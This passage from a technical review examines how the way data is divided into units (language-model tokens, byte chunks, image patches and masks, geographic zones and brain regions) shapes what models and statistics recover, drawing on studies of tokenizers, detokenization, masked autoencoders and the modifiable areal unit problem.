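| Similarity rating | +0.59 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| Chance of being picked as the odd one out | −29.4 points | −45.5 points | −42.5 points |

These figures account for whether the radicals match and for similarity of meaning as measured by FastText, a separate system that treats each character as a whole. In the first task, GPT-4o and Llama 3 were more likely to answer "yes" for characters that shared only a token than for those that shared only a radical. Haslett had to test these two models on rarer characters because they have single tokens for many common ones, so the result doesn't show that they are more easily misled than GPT-4.

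Giving every character its own token would remove the misleading cuts, but also the clue to a character's radical. When two characters had the same radical, GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.986 if each character was three single-byte tokens, and only 0.219 if each was one token. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.999 and 0.432, although the first is based on only 17 pairs. Both models did worse on the single-token pairs even though single-token characters are more common in text. In the odd-one-out task, GPT-4 picked the character with a different radical with probability 0.987 for three-token characters and 0.409 for single-token ones.

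Three-token characters with the same radical nearly always begin with the same byte, so the models may just have been matching tokens. Haslett considers this a benefit of small tokens rather than a flaw in the test. Merging three bytes into one token loses no information, but the network receives only an arbitrary label and has to learn from other text what the character contains.

The effect also appears in European languages, though it is smaller. Haslett used groups of four words whose shared suffix was also their last token, such as "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping". To each group he added a fifth word with the same suffix but a different last token, such as "whimpering", which ends in the token "pering". If the models ignored tokens, they would pick the fifth word 20% of the time. Averaged over 12 languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it 34% of the time and Llama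 3 picked it 26% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in English for all three models, but not in every language. When the fifth word had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90% of the time.

All of this evidence comes from the models' answers. Haslett infers from it that tokens distort how the models represent meaning, but didn't examine their activations. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

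### Training models that differ only in their tokenizer

A more direct way to measure a tokenizer's effect is to train the same model several times with different tokenizers. *TokSuite* did this with 14 existing tokenizers. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding in each model. The models were then tested on easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and on the same questions with typing errors, missing accents, unusual spellings and other changes.

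The models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy on average. The model using TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with just 32,000 tokens, lost the least. The researchers suspect this is because TokenMonster limits the number of ways to tokenize the same word. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster doesn't. However, its model was also less accurate on the original questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. The model using ByT5, which splits text into single bytes, lost 22% on average but only 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, where the average loss was 11%.

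Small errors in text can hurt a model's performance because they change how the tokenizer splits the text. When the space is missing from the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days"), the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produces gü + ns + ay + ısı, in which "ns" contains the end of one word and the start of the next. Larger models did not do much better. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, performance fell by 26% for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and by 22% for one with 7 billion.

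One of the biggest differences between the models came from coarse-graining. When the questions used decorative Unicode letters, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but the model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%. XGLM replaces decorative letters with plain ones before it tokenizes the text. This makes the model more robust but prevents it from reproducing the original styling.

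The 14 tokenizers differ in many ways at once, so *TokSuite* can't show which property matters. A larger release, *Tokenizer ablations*, contains 220 models of 0.22 to 1.27 billion parameters, trained from scratch with 94 tokenizers. Within each of its five training set-ups, every model was trained on the same documents in the same order.

*TokEval*, one of the studies based on these models, compared 29 tokenizers and found that models predicted text better if their tokenizer used its vocabulary more evenly. The rank correlation between evenness and prediction error was −0.80 for the languages in the training data. Splitting the names in computer code more often correlated with worse prediction of ordinary language, at 0.53 and 0.57 on two test sets. These correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.17 among tokenizers built with plain byte-pair encoding, so the original figures probably reflected differences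 between vocabulary-building methods. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses the *TokSuite* models and two other collections, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

These are effects on performance, and two models could score the same but represent words differently. Scores could also differ because one model trained on more text. The *TokSuite* models all trained on the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for the Gemma 2 tokenizer. Training four models on the same amount of text instead changed their accuracy on the original questions, but the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

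### How a network joins the pieces

The same text can usually be split into tokens from a given vocabulary in many ways, but a tokenizer always chooses the same split. Researchers can bypass the tokenizer and give a trained model an unusual split. Only the grouping of characters changes, so the test isolates how well the model can compensate for that change.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports how this affects accuracy on many benchmarks. These are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

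| Model | Usual tokens | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 94.4% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 91.3% | 78.7% | 69.8% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 85.4% | 48.4% | 36.4% |

When text is split into single characters, Qwen loses little accuracy, while OLMo 2 loses more than half. To find out what happens between input and output, several groups have looked for whole words in the networks' activations. They call the joining of pieces into words detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study, which proposed that a network's first layers map multi-token words to a representation of their meaning.

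Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that have their own token into smaller pieces, for example "cats" into ca + ts. They then compared the network's state at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2, the original word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer for 93.2% of words, and in the best single layer for just over 80%.

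Words that are always split into several tokens have no single embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues instead took the model's state at each word's last token and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. For 77.4% of these words, the model produced the right word when given the state from at least one layer. No layer's state worked for the other 22.6%, so the network may not store every word as a unit.

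In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out where the network joins the pieces of a cut word. They compared the network's state for the cut word, near the end of processing, with its state for the whole word. A high similarity means that the network has joined the pieces successfully. In Llama 2, "po + or" reached a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but "err + or" reached only 0.48 with "error". The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter then took the second layer's output from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and copied it from the "po + or" run into the "err + or" run. This moved the network's state towards "poor", closing 53% of the gap between failure and success.

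They also compared words with the same first piece, such as fo + lder, which worked, and fo + od, which didn't. Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in 12 models from eight families, although in some models they took up to ten layers.

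Splitting a word where a linguist would doesn't necessarily make it easier for the model to recover the word. When "advanced" was split into "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models use the words they recover. They gave models text split into single characters and removed the direction that corresponds to each recovered word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed it from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started later. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the early layers also reduced word recovery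 and accuracy.

However, the share of original tokens that can be recovered from a model does not reliably predict how well it handles character input. On ARC-Easy, Yang and colleagues recovered 54% of the original tokens from Qwen 2.5 and 70% from a small version of Llama 3.2, but Qwen lost only 2.3 points of accuracy when reading characters, while Llama lost 35.8. Either Qwen can use the characters without rebuilding the usual tokens, or it rebuilds them in a form that this method doesn't detect.

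In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tracked the repair during the training of OLMo 2. They gave the model programming problems split into tokens in different ways and measured how much each split changed the network's state at the end of the prompt. The average change shrank during training in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew, and it never disappeared. Typing errors produced the same pattern, so part of the improvement may be a general tolerance for unusual input.

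In another test, more specific to tokens, they showed OLMo 2 a passage cut into unusual tokens, told it that the next passage was identical, and measured how well it predicted that passage in its usual tokens. The average surprise fell from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.06 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 8% to 94%. The same 7-billion-parameter model drops from 85.4% to 48.4% on ARC-Easy when the text is cut randomly. Evidently, it can work out what the pieces spell and still do much worse at answering questions about them.

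This helps reconcile the work on detokenization with Haslett's results. A network can recover a word's identity and still carry traces of the pieces, which can affect its judgements. The studies also test different things. Busigin and Pinter used only words that have a token of their own, so the network had already learned how to represent the whole word. Haslett's characters and suffixes include many that the model always reads in pieces. A character that is a single token needs no repair, but the network still has to learn what the character contains.

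### Models that choose their own boundaries

Some models have no fixed vocabulary and instead group bytes into chunks as they read. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), developed at Meta, a small network first predicts each byte from the ones before it. *KazByte* (2026) explains that a new chunk starts wherever the entropy of this prediction exceeds a fixed threshold. After "langu", for instance, the next letter is almost certainly "a", so the chunk continues. After a space, many letters are possible, so a new chunk is likely to start. A small encoder turns each chunk into a single vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. According to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026), chunks average about four bytes.

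H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide text into chunks while it learns to predict the text. With one level of chunks, it puts most boundaries at spaces. With two levels, the upper one often groups words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as". H-Net often still divides text between words when the spaces are missing.

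The chunks don't always match words, though. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives an example where a standard H-Net cuts "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", puts "the" in the same chunk as "ecking", and splits "model" into three chunks. A version with a more flexible chunking rate keeps "checking" and "model" whole. *H-Net++* (2025) adapts the method to languages with complex word forms and aims to cut words between their meaningful parts.

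The resemblance to words may be a by-product of prediction. The large transformer runs once per chunk, so the model does extra computation at each boundary. *SOMBRERO* (2026), which steers boundaries towards bytes that are hard to predict, points out that starting a chunk at a space puts this computation just before the first letter of the next word, which is often the hardest letter to predict.

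But a byte with few plausible values can still be hard to predict correctly. In "48 + 24 = 72", the byte after the equals sign and space is clearly a digit, so its entropy is at most about 3.32 bits, the entropy of a random digit. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) tested a version of BLT that starts chunks at only 10% of bytes, which puts the entropy threshold at about this level. In a set of maths solutions, the entropy rule started a chunk at only 16% of the calculated results, and the model got 19.0% of the results right. With the same number of chunks but a boundary after every equals sign, it got 51.8% right. As with number tokens, the grouping determined how much computation the model could do before producing the answer. The experiment shows an effect on performance but doesn't show how the model's representation of the numbers changed.

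Even in these models, people still decide roughly how large the units are, by setting the entropy threshold in BLT and by choosing the number of levels and a target average chunk size in H-Net. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), which compares several of these methods, trained one H-Net with a penalty that pulled the average towards six bytes and another with a target of three. Without such a target, training would do little to favour long chunks, because every extra boundary gives the network more computation to work with.

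People also chose the byte encoding. In UTF-8, the Chinese characters 茶 ("tea") and 茎 ("stem"), which share the grass radical, begin with the same two bytes. So do 骆 ("camel") and 骶 ("tailbone"), which have different radicals. A model that reads UTF-8 receives these shared bytes wherever it divides the text.

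## Patches and masks in image models

A photograph has no marked boundaries between units, so most image models cut it into equal squares. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which processes these squares, called patches, the way a language model processes tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each), which the network's first step turns into a single vector.

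Masked autoencoding, a way to train image models without labels, also cuts images into square patches, but it does so in order to hide a random share of them, often 75%. An encoder network processes only the visible patches, and a smaller decoder network uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the hidden pixels. The error is the mean squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels. After training, researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder for other tasks.

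The reading patch is the square that the network takes in as one token, so it sets the input variables. The masking unit is the smallest square that training hides or leaves visible as a whole, so it affects what the network has to predict and what it can use to make the prediction. The two are easy to confuse because the standard masked autoencoder uses the same squares, 16 pixels wide, for both. But a network can read patches 8 pixels wide while training hides squares 32 pixels wide, each containing 16 patches.

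### How a mask selects a latent variable

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023), Kong, Ma and colleagues introduced the idea that each mask determines which latent variables a network recovers. They assume that a hierarchy of latent variables generates the image. High-level variables, such as the kind of object, generate lower-level ones, such as the shapes of its parts, and these generate the pixels. Each step adds random detail, such as texture.

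Their theory requires that no pixel directly affects another, that the hierarchy has no loops, and that every step is invertible. A step is invertible if a variable's value determines the values of its direct causes and the random detail added at that step.

Suppose a top latent z₁ generates two middle latents, z₂ and z₃. The latent z₂ generates pixels x₁ and x₂, and z₃ generates pixels x₃ and x₄. To keep the arithmetic simple, let z₁ be one fair coin flip, and let every other variable copy its parent and append a fair coin flip of its own. Each middle latent then has 2 bits of entropy, and each pixel has 3.

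Kong and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the latent variables that the hidden and visible pixels share. From each hidden pixel, it moves up the tree until it reaches a latent variable that also has a visible descendant, and adds that variable to a list. It then removes any variable that has another listed variable below it on a path to a visible pixel, because the lower variable already determines the higher one.

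- If the mask hides x₁, the algorithm stops at z₂, which also generates the visible x₂.
- If the mask hides x₁ and x₂, z₂ has no visible descendants, so the algorithm moves up to z₁.
- If the mask hides x₁, x₂ and x₃, the algorithm reaches z₁ from the first two and z₃ from the third. Since z₃ is on the path from z₁ to the visible x₄, only z₃ stays on the list.

| Hidden | Visible | Shared latents | Shared information |
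|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃, x₄ | z₂ | 2 bits |
| x₁, x₂ | x₃, x₄ | z₁ | 1 bit |
| x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₄ | z₂ and z₃ | 3 bits |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₄ | z₃ | 2 bits |

Only hiding a whole branch isolates z₁. The other masks keep z₁, since both middle latents include its coin, but mix it with detail. A mask that hides two of the four pixels at random isolates z₁ for only two of the six possible pairs. When the mask instead hides one of two fixed pairs of pixels, it always isolates z₁ if each pair matches a branch, and never does if the pairs are x₂ with x₃ and x₁ with x₄.

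The first theorem states that every mask has exactly one smallest set of shared latents. The hidden and visible parts of the image are each an invertible function of these latents and some detail specific to that part. The hidden part's detail is independent of everything in the visible part. The shared latents are a natural latent for that split of the image because either part determines them and the two parts are independent given them.

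The second theorem shows that an optimally trained encoder recovers the shared latents, up to a re-encoding, if the network meets several conditions. The decoder must be locally invertible almost everywhere, the encoder's output must be part of an invertible function of the visible pixels, and the model as a whole must lose no information. The network must also have the right number of dimensions for the shared latents and for the hidden part's own detail.

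The proof uses the fact that the hidden pixels don't depend on details specific to the visible part. The model's shared variables therefore can't depend on those details either, or the model's hidden pixels would vary with them. The same argument with the two parts swapped shows that the shared variables can't depend on details specific to the hidden part, so they depend only on the true shared latents.

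Invertibility is a strong assumption for photographs. It implies that any small group of pixels determines every latent variable above it, so a few pixels of blue sky would be enough to tell whether the picture shows a bird or an aeroplane. The theory also treats the hidden detail as random, whereas the decoder used in practice is deterministic and does best by predicting an average. The theorems cover one mask at a time, while a real encoder trains on a random mixture of masks.

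### Masking ratios and masking units in practice

Kong and colleagues trained masked autoencoders on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and varied how much of each image they hid, masking in 16-pixel units. They then trained a linear probe to classify the images and tested it on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. They measured shape bias as the share of these test images classified by shape.

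| Share hidden | Linear probe accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 0.135 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 0.255 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 0.246 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 0.256 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 0.201 |

The theory suggests that very small and very large masks lead to low-level latents. Both measures do fall at the extremes, but the results fit the theory only loosely. Kong and colleagues describe the representations at 90% as similar to those at 10%, yet the probe was 15.5 points more accurate at 90% than at 10%, and more accurate than at 50%. In the middle of the range, shape bias is almost the same at 25% and 75%, but probe accuracy differs by 14 points. The drop at 90% could simply be because the encoder sees a tenth of each image in training and the whole image in the test.

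Linear probes are also an indirect test of the theory, because the second theorem allows any re-encoding of the shared latents, including ones that a linear probe can't decode.

In a second experiment, Kong and colleagues hid 75% of each image and varied the size of the masking unit, while keeping the network's input patches at 8 pixels. They write that accuracy drops with 32-pixel masking units, but their results for this experiment show accuracy rising. The drop occurs in separate runs, reported in the appendix, in which the input patch size changed along with the masking unit.

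| Masking unit | Accuracy with 8-pixel reading patches | Accuracy with reading patches as large as the masking unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| 16 pixels | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| 32 pixels | 73.3% | 55.5% |

With 32-pixel masking units, enlarging the reading patch from 8 to 32 pixels lowered the score by 17.8 points. Coarse-graining probably explains part of this drop. A 32-pixel patch contains 3,072 numbers, but a network of this size represents each token with only 768, so it has to discard information at the first step. An 8-pixel patch contains 192 numbers and a 16-pixel patch contains exactly 768, so both fit.

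Larger masking units helped even more on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. Accuracy rose from 10.7% with 8-pixel units to 18.8% with 16-pixel units and 28.3% with 32-pixel units. The drawings keep the shapes of objects but not their usual colours and textures, so the result supports the claim that larger units lead to higher-level features. The experiment doesn't show the decline that the theory predicts for extreme masks, although units larger than 32 pixels might cause one.

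A simpler explanation is that a network can reconstruct pixels near the edge of a hidden square by continuing nearby colours and lines. In an 8-pixel square, 44% of the pixels are on the edge, compared with 23% in a 16-pixel square and 12% in a 32-pixel square. Kong and colleagues suggest leaving these pixels out of the error when the aim is to learn high-level features. This explanation is compatible with their hierarchy, in which neighbouring pixels share low-level latents, but doesn't require a hierarchy.

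### Fresh masks and reused masks

The theorems describe a network that has fitted the distribution of images perfectly. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, study how the amount of data a network needs depends on the number of different masks used for each image. Their model has no hierarchy. One latent variable affects all the measurements, and each measurement has independent noise, stronger in some than in others. The network has to summarize each case in a single number.

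An example with three pixels shows why masks help. Let pixels A and B both equal a latent variable with variance 1, and let C be pure noise with variance 10. A network that has to reconstruct all three pixels from one number does best by storing C, which varies the most. A network that has to predict masked pixels from visible ones can't use A and B to predict C, but it can predict B perfectly from A. It therefore reduces its error by learning the variable that A and B share.

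For a linear network, Medina Moreira and colleagues show that the two kinds of training reward a direction r in the data by these amounts:

Without masks: rᵀΣr

With masks: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

Here r has length 1, Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements, diag Σ is its diagonal, which contains the variances, and ρ is the share of measurements hidden. In the example, the direction of C has a reward of 10 without masks and 0 with them. The direction that weights A and B equally has a reward of 2 without masks and ρ(1 − ρ) with them. Both objectives also contain penalties, and the masked objective discourages reliance on noisy measurements.

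Without masks, the linear network is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that under certain kinds of uneven noise, this direction loses all alignment with the latent variable as the number of measurements grows, however many cases there are per measurement. Masked training with fresh masks finds a direction partly aligned with the latent variable, provided there are enough cases per measurement. When the noise is equally strong everywhere, masked training has no such advantage in their calculations.

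They saw a related problem in a vision transformer trained to reconstruct whole images from 100 ImageNet categories. Its features were most useful for classification after only six passes through the data, then became less useful even though the reconstructions kept improving, including on new images.

To study the number of masks, they gave each case K fixed masks and reused them throughout training. For weak signals and several common types of network, a calculation from statistical physics gives the number of cases per measurement at which the network starts to recover the latent variable:

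n/d ≈ (κ₂/β²) × [1 + (1/K)(1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1)]

Here n is the number of cases, d is the number of measurements, β is the strength of the signal, and κ₂ measures how uneven the noise is. Drawing a fresh mask every time corresponds to an unlimited K, which leaves only the first factor. If masks hide 75% of the measurements, using one mask per case requires 2.7 times as many cases as using fresh masks, while using ten requires 1.2 times as many. If masks hide 10% or 90%, using one mask per case requires 5.6 times as many.

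A different reason to avoid extreme masking ratios is that each mask gives the network little to learn from when almost everything or almost nothing is visible. This probably doesn't explain the drop at 90% in Kong and colleagues' experiment, which followed the standard procedure of drawing fresh masks and made 800 passes through the data. With 800 masks per image, the formula gives an excess of only about 0.6%.

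Standard training also crops and flips images at random, so even a fixed mask hides different content each time. Medina Moreira and colleagues suspected that this conceals the benefit of fresh masks, so they trained without cropping and flipping. At a masking ratio of 75%, a vision transformer's top five guesses included the correct category 51.2% of the time with one fixed mask per image and 68.8% of the time with fresh masks. Turning cropping and flipping back on greatly narrowed the gap, mainly by improving the results with fixed masks. They also found that a small language model trained to fill in hidden words did better with more masks, averaging 62.7 on eight language tasks with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks.

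So the masking ratio and masking unit don't fully describe the choice of what to hide. Changing K changes how much a network learns from the same images, even though the chance of hiding any particular pixel stays the same. But this theory covers only independently hidden measurements and a single latent variable, so it doesn't address Kong and colleagues' question of which latents a particular mask selects.

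### Smaller reading patches

In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs and shrank the input patches step by step to a single pixel. For full-sized images they used Adventurer, a network whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

| Reading patch | Tokens per image | Accuracy | GPU-hours per pass through the data |
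|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 196 | 82.6% | 0.45 |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 83.9% | 1.76 |
| 4 pixels | 3,136 | 84.3% | 6.86 |
| 2 pixels | 12,544 | 84.5% | 27.45 |
| 1 pixel | 50,176 | 84.6% | 115.08 |

Accuracy improved at every step, but mostly at the first. A vision transformer compares every token with every other, so the compute it needs grows faster, from 0.36 to an estimated 968 GPU-hours per pass.

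Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from smaller patches to information that larger patches lose. To check that longer sequences weren't responsible, they kept 16-pixel patches and added tokens by interpolating between the existing ones. On 128-by-128-pixel images, interpolating from 64 to 1,024 tokens raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 0.1 points, while smaller patches raised it by 4.2.

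This shows that extra tokens aren't enough, but it doesn't show that the larger patches lost information. The transformer in this test represents each token with 768 numbers, as many as a 16-pixel patch contains, so its first step could preserve all the information in the patch. Loss of information is more plausible in smaller networks, which generally use shorter vectors. Going from 16-pixel patches to single pixels on these images helped the smallest Adventurer network most, by 8.1 points, but it also helped the two largest by 3.4 and 3.3. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) proposes that patch size matters because it changes the local inputs a network learns from, which could also explain the gains in larger networks. A network applies the same first step to every patch, and small patches give it more examples of simpler inputs.

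Earlier experiments support this. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images. A small network was 83.7% accurate with 2-by-2-pixel patches and 86.4% accurate with single pixels. When the network was first trained as a masked autoencoder, its accuracy was 87.4% and 87.7%, so the gap shrank from 2.7 points to 0.3. A 2-by-2 patch contains only 12 numbers, far fewer than the network's vectors can hold. The larger patches evidently contained nearly all the information the network needed, but were harder to learn from using labels alone.

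Nguyen and colleagues also explain why the advantage of single pixels was easy to miss. If the number of tokens is fixed at 196, switching from 16-pixel patches to single pixels requires shrinking the image from 224 by 224 pixels to 14 by 14. Accuracy then falls because shrinking the image removes detail, even though the patches are smaller.

When each token is a single pixel, the order of the tokens also matters. Adventurer processes the two-dimensional image as one long sequence. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes HyenaND, a type of layer that keeps the two-dimensional grid. At every patch size tested, from 16 pixels down to 2, networks that combined HyenaND with attention outperformed comparable networks that process the image as a sequence, and they used fewer parameters. The layers also differ in other ways, so the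 grid may not explain all of the improvement.

### Which pixels belong together

Which pixels a patch contains matters, as well as how many. Nguyen and colleagues swapped pairs of pixels across the whole image before cutting it into tokens of 256 pixels, using the same swaps for every image. This only re-encodes the image, since anyone who knew the swaps could undo them. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 77.5% when the swaps moved about 80% of the pixels, and to 57.6% when they moved nearly all of them. Removing all information about the locations of ordinary patches lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

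One reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same thing, so an ordinary patch groups related pixels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason. A network uses the same weights for every patch, which works because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears, but after the swaps the same edge produces a different pattern in each token. This would explain why single pixels work well as tokens even though they don't group neighbours.

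One way to keep related pixels in the same patch is to use superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels whose borders often follow the outlines of objects. *A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) compared superpixels with square patches while keeping the rest of the transformer and the training the same. Superpixels differ in size and shape, so the researchers had to resample each one to a fixed size, which loses detail. With colour and position alone, superpixels did worse than squares. When the researchers added a summary of how brightness changes within each superpixel, the two were about equally accurate.

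Lew, Jang and colleagues report larger benefits in *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024). Their superpixel networks beat transformers with square patches by 3.5 points at the tiny size, 1.1 at small and 0.5 at base. However, they also added a convolutional layer that extracts local features before the network groups the pixels. Their networks beat Aasan and colleagues' superpixel networks by 5.9 points at the small size and 1.9 at base, so superpixels alone can't account for the results.

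### Comparing the learned features

Most of these studies compare scores, but a few also look at what the networks learned. Aasan and colleagues classified each image by finding the images most similar to it in the network's internal space. On ImageNet and another set of fairly high-resolution photographs, this worked better with superpixels than with squares, which suggests that the networks arrange images differently. Maps of the pixels responsible for a prediction were also more faithful with superpixels. This may be partly because a map made of square patches can't follow an outline.

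Smaller patches also seem to make the position of objects easier to read. Wang and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, using only a linear layer on top of the main network. The overlap score between predicted and true regions rose from 44.0 with 16-pixel patches to 46.8 with 2-pixel patches. A more complex output network raised the 16-pixel score to 45.7, but it helped less as patches got smaller. The main network was also trained on this task, so the linear layer wasn't reading fixed features.

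*FlexiViT* (2022) compares features more directly. It trains a single vision transformer to work with many patch sizes and measures how similarly the network represents the same images at different patch sizes. The patch representations were similar up to the network's sixth block of layers, differed from there on, and became similar again in the last block. The vector that summarizes the whole image stayed similar throughout. So the network can reach much the same result through different intermediate representations when the patch size changes. But it used mostly the same weights for every patch size and learned the same task with all of them, which would tend to make the results agree. Networks trained separately, each with its own patch size, might differ more.

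## Groups of sensors, regions and time steps

An image model usually receives every pixel of a photograph, however it divides the image. Analysts of maps, brain scans and time series often replace each block of measurements with an average or a total before they look for relationships between the blocks.

### Redrawing the zones of Iowa

Census offices publish figures for areas whose borders someone has to choose. Dividing the same people into different areas can give different statistical results, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the first observations of the problem to 1934 and its name to Openshaw and Taylor, who studied Iowa in 1979.

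Openshaw and Taylor found a correlation of 0.35 between the Republican share of the vote and the share of older residents across Iowa's 99 counties. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. They then merged the counties into six zones in several ways.

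| Six zones based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Existing congressional districts | 0.27 |
| Districts proposed by Republicans | 0.48 |
| Districts proposed by Democrats | 0.63 |
| Functional regions | 0.71 |
| Urban and rural types | 0.86 |

They also generated thousands of other zonings by computer. At many zone counts, the correlations ranged from −0.999 to 0.999, and with 72 zones they still ranged from −0.579 to 0.927. They didn't check whether any authority would plausibly draw such zones.

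Extreme values are uncommon when the borders are random. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* describes a simulation on the same map of counties, using artificial data with the original correlation of 0.35. Over 1,000 random zonings, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 with 45 zones and from −0.76 to 0.90 with 10. But the standard deviation of the correlation with 10 zones was only 0.26. It would be about 0.29 for samples of ten independent observations from a population with a correlation of 0.35, so much of this instability would be expected with only ten data points.

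### Scale and zoning

Geographers separate the effect of scale (the size of the zones) from the effect of zoning (where the borders run when the number of zones stays the same). A square region with nine districts shows how zoning alone can reverse the relationship between two variables, X and Y. Each cell lists the value of X, then the value of Y.

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
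| Middle | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| South | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Across the nine districts, the correlation between X and Y is 0. If we merge each column into a zone, the zone averages are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the correlation is 1. If we merge each row instead, the averages are (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2), and the correlation is −1.

The explanation is in the covariance, which measures how far two variables move together and is the numerator of the correlation:

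total covariance = covariance between zones + average covariance within zones

Pooling discards the last term. In this region, X and Y both rise from west to east, which contributes 2/3 to the covariance, but from north to south X rises while Y falls, which contributes −2/3. These contributions cancel across the nine districts. Merging the districts within each column removes the north–south part, and merging those within each row removes the west–east part.

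Pooling also discards the variance of X and of Y within zones, which shrinks the denominator of the correlation. The correlation can therefore rise or fall as zones get larger. It often rises, because averaging cancels local variation and leaves the regional pattern the variables share. In Washington, D.C., Wong found a correlation of 0.28 between the numbers of white and elderly residents in 433 small census areas, and 0.32 after merging these into 188 larger ones. The difference is small, and because these are counts, both correlations partly reflect how many people live in each area.

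*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* shows that merging regions does not always raise the correlation between two variables. When the simulation merged 400 regions into 40, the covariance shrank by about 58% if neighbouring regions were very similar and by about 96% if they tended to differ. But the variances shrank too, so an initial correlation of 0.80 fell only to an average of 0.75 with similar neighbours and stayed at 0.80 with differing ones.

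Regression coefficients also depend on where the borders are drawn. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) scattered artificial events over a 100-by-100 grid, merged the cells into square blocks, and then shifted the blocks by one cell. When the events were unevenly distributed, one predictor's coefficient was significantly negative for single cells but significantly positive under most of the groupings. They recommend that researchers use theory to justify their spatial units, because repeating the analysis with one other set of units offers little reassurance.

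King (1996), in *Why context should not count*, blames the statistics instead. A country's total vote is the same wherever the district borders run, but the average of the district results depends on them. In Wong's figures for Washington, for example, the city was 69% non-white, but the areas' percentages averaged 72% across the 188 census areas and 56% across 27 postal areas, because an average of percentages gives a small area as much weight as a large one. King therefore proposes using statistics that don't depend on the borders, except when the effect of the borders is itself the question. He concedes that such statistics are harder to find for relationships between variables. In the nine-district example, the missing covariance is no longer in the pooled data.

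### Brain regions

Functional MRI records a signal from thousands of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. To study how parts of the brain influence one another, researchers usually choose a set of regions, called a parcellation, and reduce each region to a single time series. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2018), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, describe the two standard methods, averaging the voxels and taking their first principal component. They recommend instead keeping all the voxels of a region as a group.

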